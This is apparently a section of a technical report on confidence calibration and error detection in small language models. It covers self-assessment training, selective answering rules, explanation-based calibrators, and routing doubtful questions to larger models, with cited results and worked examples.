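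A model's stated confidence can also depend on wording that isn't evidence for its answer. In the Matthau example, the model's stated confidence in a wrong film rose from 0.2 to 1.0 with a prompt that led it to cite sources it hadn't consulted, in phrases like "Based on reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia".

Training can make the estimate more useful. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReFIne*, trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to finish each solution with a short self-assessment and a score from 0 to 10. Part of the reward was

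1 − (s/10 − c)²

where s is the score and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This rewards honest estimates. If a model is right 70% of the time on some kind of problem, a score of 7 earns 0.79 on average and a score of 10 earns 0.70.

The trained scores ranked answers well on AIME 2024, with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.87, but less well on GSM8K, with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.68. Comparison models trained only for correct answers ranked GSM8K answers no better than chance. On GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter comparison model had a calibration error of 0.708, compared with 0.043 for the model given the new training. Because the comparison model solves most of these problems, an error that large must come from underconfidence, so the improvement doesn't show that the new training reduces overconfidence.

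To test whether the score depends on the rationale, Sun and colleagues replaced random words and numbers in the finished text with arbitrary tokens, kept the final answer, and had the model assess itself again.

| Average score, intact → corrupted | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 6.7 → 5.2 | 5.5 → 4.4 | 9.3 → 8.7 | 9.6 → 9.3 |
| 4 billion | 7.5 → 7.0 | 6.8 → 6.5 | 9.5 → 9.4 | 9.7 → 9.6 |
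| 8 billion | 8.6 → 8.2 | 7.1 → 6.5 | 9.8 → 9.5 | 9.8 → 9.7 |

Every average score fell, so the score depends partly on the text. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models evaluate the coherence of their own reasoning. The smallest model's scores fell the most on every test, but the drops are small for damage of this kind. The 8-billion-parameter model still gave its corrupted GSM8K solutions 9.7 out of 10. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, right answers with corrupted rationales scored higher than wrong answers with intact ones. The score must therefore depend heavily on something other than the soundness of the steps, such as how hard the question looks.

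### Signs of uncertainty inside 1-billion-parameter models

A small model can also sound sure without writing a rationale. Very small models tend to answer confidently when asked for the freezing point of water on the invented Planet Xylon. In a small informal experiment, the experimenter looked for signs of doubt inside Llama-3.2-1B and a Qwen2.5 model of about the same size by converting the activity at each layer into word probabilities and adding up those for words such as "unknown" and "fictional". In both models, the total spiked in one layer, then fell in later ones. Replacing the activity of one attention head with its activity on an ordinary question lowered the total by about 14% in Llama and 7% in Qwen.

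The experimenter thinks the models detect uncertainty and then suppress it. The evidence is weak, because it comes from a few similar prompts and the word list included common words such as "made" and "up". The Llama head also seemed to respond to unfamiliar words, which is not the same as registering a lack of knowledge. A model could react strongly to "Xylon" and not at all to a familiar name whose details it has wrong. Neither model wrote a rationale, so the experiment can't show whether writing one hides such signals.

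### The model's own text as evidence

On the self-grounding account, the model supplies the context that its answer then fits. How much should that fit raise anyone's trust in the answer? By Bayes' rule, it depends on how much more often the model writes a supportive rationale for right answers than for wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and its rationale clearly supports its answer in 90% of the right cases and 85% of the wrong ones. The odds that a supported answer is right are then

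(0.70 / 0.30) × (0.90 / 0.85) ≈ 2.47

or about 71%, barely more than before anyone read the rationale.

More reasoning from the same model doesn't make its confidence more reliable. Welch and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B reason and answer several times in one conversation, with its earlier attempts left in the context. After one round, the probability it assigned to its answer rose to almost 1, without a matching gain in accuracy.

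A second model can have the same problem if it is given the first one's working. Ballon and colleagues gave models partial traces that had led another model to a wrong answer. On MMLU-Pro, models given the first 20% of such a trace and made to answer at once repeated the wrong answer 28% to 42% of the time. With the first 80%, they repeated it 57% to 75% of the time. Part of that rise may be because the questions were harder, since the first model was still wrong about them late in its trace. When the second model could continue reasoning before it answered, it still repeated the error in 40% to 60% of cases with the longer traces. The second model's agreement would be better evidence that an answer is right if it had worked from the question alone.

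## Can broken output be turned into a rule for when not to answer?

A small model that makes many mistakes can still be useful if software withholds its least reliable answers. In selective answering, the software gives the model's answer only when a confidence score passes a threshold, and otherwise refuses or sends the question elsewhere. A good rule lowers the error rate among the answers given without greatly reducing coverage, which is the share of questions answered.

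Visible breakdown is an attractive basis for such a rule because a simple program can often detect it at almost no cost.

### How many errors would the rule remove?

In this invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. A rule withholds every answer whose text visibly breaks down, including 5% of the right answers. The columns show two possible breakdown rates for the wrong answers.

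| | 40% of wrong answers break down | 10% of wrong answers break down |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers held back | 120 | 30 |
| Right answers held back | 35 | 35 |
| Share of held-back answers that are wrong | 77% | 46% |
| Coverage | 84.5% | 93.5% |
| Errors among the answers kept | 180 of 845 (21%) | 270 of 935 (29%) |

In general, if e is the model's error rate, s the share of wrong answers that the rule catches and f the share of right answers it holds back by mistake, then

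error rate among kept answers = e(1 − s) / [e(1 − s) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

Whether the rule is worth using also depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a refusal. If it is less than 1.3 times as bad, the model in the first column should answer everything, because refusing the flagged questions does more harm than good. If it is more than 4.7 times as bad, the model should refuse everything, because even its answers to unflagged questions are too risky. The rule is the best of the three policies only between those limits. In the second column, the range narrows to 2.2 to 3.5 times.

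Broken output can therefore justify distrusting an answer, but its absence is only weak evidence that the answer is correct. In the second column, its absence lowers the chance of an error only from 30% to 29%.

For the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B that Twist and colleagues tested, withholding every answer without an intact trace would have cut the error rate on GSM8K from 20% to 2%, but it would have left 40% of the questions unanswered.

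### Explanations that contradict the source

*The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) was an early test of using a model's explanations to catch its errors. Ye and Durrett worked mainly with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 far larger than the small models in this report. The model answered questions about a supplied text and explained its answers. They then checked whether each explanation agreed with the text and, separately, whether the answer followed from the explanation.

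Whether the explanation agreed with the text was usually a better guide to the answer's correctness than whether the answer followed from the explanation. On simple synthetic questions, when InstructGPT answered first and explained afterwards, the first test matched the correctness of the answer 89.6% of the time and the second 57.2%. When the explanation came first, the figures were 66.5% and 68.8% respectively. The strongest warning of errors thus came from explanations written after the answer, which could not have caused those errors.

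Ye and Durrett used this to reject answers. They went through InstructGPT's five most probable answers to each synthetic question and took the first whose explanation matched the text, which raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. For less tidy questions, they trained a calibrator, a small formula that adjusts the model's probabilities:

p̂ = softmax(W[p; v] + b)

Here p is the list of probabilities for the possible answers, and v is the share of the explanation's words that also appear in the source. W and b are weights fitted to labelled examples, and softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1.

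One test was E-SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With 128 labelled examples, the calibrator that used the explanation reached 68.5% accuracy, compared with 65.4% for one that used only the probabilities. With 32 examples, the explanation did not improve accuracy.

On a harder set of questions that combine facts from several paragraphs, using the calibrator to decide which ones to answer raised the average accuracy across all levels of coverage from 64.4% to 68.8%.

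These explanations were mostly fluent, so the calibrators detected mismatches with the source rather than visibly broken text. The calibrators also need a source to compare with, and even with one, word overlap misses small errors. One InstructGPT explanation gave a manga's chapter count as 64, which was the source's figure for a different title, although almost every other word was in the right passage.

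### A trained checker for small models

Advani's checker needs no source text. It is a neural network with about 300,000 parameters that predicts whether the language-model judges would call a rationale flawed. Its input is a numerical summary of the rationale's meaning and seven measurements of its structure, such as length and number of steps. On rationales it was not trained on, it had an F1 score of 0.86, averaged over flawed and sound rationales. It found 87% of the flawed ones, and 88% of those it flagged were flawed. It takes 5 to 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, about a hundredth of the time the judges need.

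However, the checker detects flawed reasoning, not wrong answers. On average, the judges rated 58% of the rationales for right answers as flawed. If the checker catches 87% of these, refusing to answer whenever it flags a rationale would withhold at least half of the right answers (0.58 × 0.87 ≈ 0.50). The checker could help decide which rationales a person should read, but it is a poor basis for refusing to answer.

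The F1 score may also be somewhat too high. Advani split the data by rationale, so different models' rationales for the same question could have ended up in both the training and test sets.

### Confidence from output probabilities

Any rule that uses breakdown has to compete with the model's own probabilities. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, turned these into a score for open-ended answers by asking the model whether its answer was correct and comparing the probabilities of the two possible replies:

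confidence = P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)]

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the confidence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The model needs to produce only one more token. For multiple-choice questions, the confidence is the probability of the chosen option divided by the total probability of all the options.

Xie and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B further in three ways, using the same questions. One was fine-tuning, in which the model imitates correct answers, including its own correct solutions to open-ended questions. The other two were GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and DPO, which trains a model to prefer one response over another. The table shows averages over seven question sets, and the last column shows GSM8K separately.

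| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy, % | AUROC | Calibration error | AUROC on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 78.2 | 0.806 | 0.163 | 0.773 |
| After fine-tuning | 82.0 | 0.879 | 0.034 | 0.897 |
| After GRPO | 80.6 | 0.809 | 0.135 | 0.799 |
| After DPO | 81.3 | 0.785 | 0.117 | 0.629 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes models overconfident because it keeps raising the probability of whatever earns a slightly higher reward. Their GRPO results show a failure to improve more than they show damage, since AUROC hardly changed and calibration error fell. But the released model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so much of the damage may have happened before their GRPO training.

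Calibration also determines whether a threshold gives useful control. In another test, the software looked up documents for a trivia question only when the model's confidence was below a threshold. With the released model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because most scores were close to 0 or 1. With the fine-tuned model, the share rose from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the software using the fine-tuned model looked up documents for 58% of questions and achieved 95% of the accuracy gain from doing so for every question. However, fine-tuning had included the same kinds of questions, and Xie and colleagues warn that the scores may be unreliable on unfamiliar ones.

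### Passing questions to a larger model

The software can also send doubtful questions to a larger model instead of refusing them. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), which is about marking educational work, gives two conditions for this to help. The small model must do worse on the questions it passes on than on those it keeps, and the larger model must do better than the small one on the questions passed on.

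Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, tested this on 250 GSM8K problems with Gemma 3 models of 1 and 12 billion parameters. For each problem, they sampled ten answers from the smaller model and grouped those with the same meaning. They measured disagreement as the entropy of the groups' shares, scaled from 0 (all ten answers agree) to 1 (all ten differ). If seven samples for the letter problem give 624 and three give 312, the disagreement score is 0.27.

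Disagreement detected the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871. Counting the calculations in the reference solution gave only 0.649, so disagreement measured more than the length of the problem. The small model was right on 37.2% of problems and the larger one on 48.4%. Sending the 56% of problems with the most disagreement to the larger model gave an accuracy of 52.8%, higher than either model alone, because the larger model sometimes failed where the small one succeeded. Of the problems sent to the larger model, the small model had already answered 13.5% correctly, and the larger model replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 4.3%.

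But this version saved no compute. If compute is proportional to model size, one answer from the larger model takes as much as twelve from the small one, so the system used 10 + 0.56 × 12 = 16.7 units per problem, compared with 12 for always using the larger model. With five samples and token probabilities added to the score, the system passed 40% of problems to the larger model, used 9.8 units per problem and reached 50.8% accuracy. That is 18% less compute than using the larger model alone, with slightly higher accuracy.

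The accuracy figures are suspiciously low, since Xie and colleagues measured 92.9% for the same 12-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Pishehvar and colleagues limited each response to 256 tokens, which probably cut off many solutions. If so, disagreement was partly a sign of unfinished text, which a program could detect from a single response. A higher token limit might also have raised accuracy more than the second model did.

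*Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoided repeated sampling by having Qwen2.5-7B state its confidence after its rationale. During training, the model attempted each problem eight times and earned less reward the further its stated confidence was from the share of correct attempts. It passed questions it was unsure about to a 32-billion-parameter model, which received only the question so that errors in the first model's rationale could not mislead it.

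| Test questions | Passed on, % | Accuracy, % | Accuracy of the larger model alone, % | Cost saved, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training problems | 59.9 | 67.5 | 69.0 | 6.7 |
| Other mathematics | 35.5 | 77.9 | 79.6 | 21.5 |
| Science and common sense | 59.0 | 69.7 | 71.4 | 16.8 |

On the other mathematics sets, skipping the same share of questions at random would have given about 75%, so the stated confidence helped choose which questions to skip.

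Probability scores work better on some tasks than on others. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used the gap in probability between the two most likely options to decide which questions to pass from models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters to models of 3 to 4 billion. The models answered without a rationale. When half the questions were passed on, this method beat random selection by 1.4 to 4.7 percentage points on reading comprehension and by 2.5 to 5.6 points on identifying topics. It gave no consistent benefit on knowledge and reasoning questions, where 63% to 86% of even the most confident fifth of answers were wrong.

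Hossen and colleagues also measured the savings. Compared with using the larger model for every question, passing it only a quarter of them cut running time by 28% to 58% and energy use by 26% to 63%. Passing it half of them saved at most 32% of the time and 37% of the energy, and in one case saved no energy.

Disagreement can also fail to reveal an error if the model makes the same mistake every time. *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) found that Gemma 3 1B answered multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions so consistently that the system never passed a question on, even though many answers were wrong. The same model's disagreement was very informative on GSM8K. One likely reason for the difference is that the models in Mudgal's study usually answered in a few tokens, while Pishehvar and colleagues asked for written steps, which gave the samples more room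 to diverge. Mudgal's results are rough because each test used only 20 to 50 questions.

A larger model doesn't help if it lacks the answer too. In a preliminary test on facts about obscure subjects, Pishehvar and colleagues found that both Gemma models were wrong on 72% of questions. When confidence is low on such questions, looking up the answer would be better than asking a larger model.

### Building and checking a rule

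These results suggest an order of work for anyone who wants to use breakdown as a warning:

1. **Label a sample of real questions.** Save the model's complete outputs and mark each final answer right or wrong. A small pilot can mislead badly. With 15 questions, Pishehvar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.857 for token probabilities on synthetic arithmetic, but with 96 questions it was 0.43, slightly worse than chance.
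2. **Measure breakdown in right and wrong answers separately.** Define it first, for example as repeated text, a missing answer or a response that stops partway. If 12 of 30 wrong answers break down, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 58%. With 120 of 300, the range narrows to 35% to 46%.
3. **Compare breakdown with answer probability alone.** If the breakdown rule holds back 155 answers, hold back the 155 with the lowest probability instead and count the errors in each group. Then try both signals together, since breakdown may catch errors that probability misses. A measure of how hard the question looks is another useful comparison. On synthetic arithmetic, counting digits and operations predicted errors about as well as sampling ten answers did.
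4. **Set the threshold.** Choose it according to the cost of errors and refusals, using one part of the sample, then measure coverage and the error rate on the rest.
5. **Recheck when the questions change.** This includes changes of language. When Hossen and colleagues applied one threshold to four languages and passed on half of all questions, the rates for individual languages differed by up to 30 percentage points. A new model version or different sampling settings can also change how often text breaks down.

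If an answer was held back because the response looped or hit the token limit, the software can first retry at a higher temperature or with a higher limit, and turn to a larger model only if that fails.

### When training removes the warning

A developer who can detect broken output can also train the model to avoid it. If that training makes the text tidier without improving the answers, the model in the invented example could move from the first column to the second, with the same 300 errors and far fewer warnings.

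The evidence that this happens in small models is indirect. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B with rewards for correct answers but not for accurate confidence. On problems from the training source, the share of problems it passed on fell from 43.6% to 1.0%, while its error rate fell only from 57.3% to 42.4%. The doubt that almost disappeared was a stated number, not broken text, and the training did not target it. Averaged over all the test sets, that number had ranked answers no better than chance even before training.

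Pipis and colleagues reduced breakdown without a matching improvement in accuracy, though they did so by changing the sampling temperature, not the training. They trained small transformers to find the one correct path out of five in a simple network. At temperature 0, the models kept returning to the start. Higher temperatures removed most of these loops, but in the hardest version of the task accuracy stayed close to chance because the models hadn't learned which path to take.

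Training a model to avoid broken output can also remove some of the errors themselves, as Liquid AI's training against loops did. Reinforcement learning does not always make text tidier, though. Pipis and colleagues found that after a light round of it, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning model looped about as much as before.

To test this directly, a researcher could train two copies of a small model, one with a penalty for visible breakdown and one without, then compare how many errors each makes and what share of those errors come with visible breakdown. Until someone has done this for a given model, its developer should assume that rates measured before training with the penalty no longer apply, and should label a new sample.
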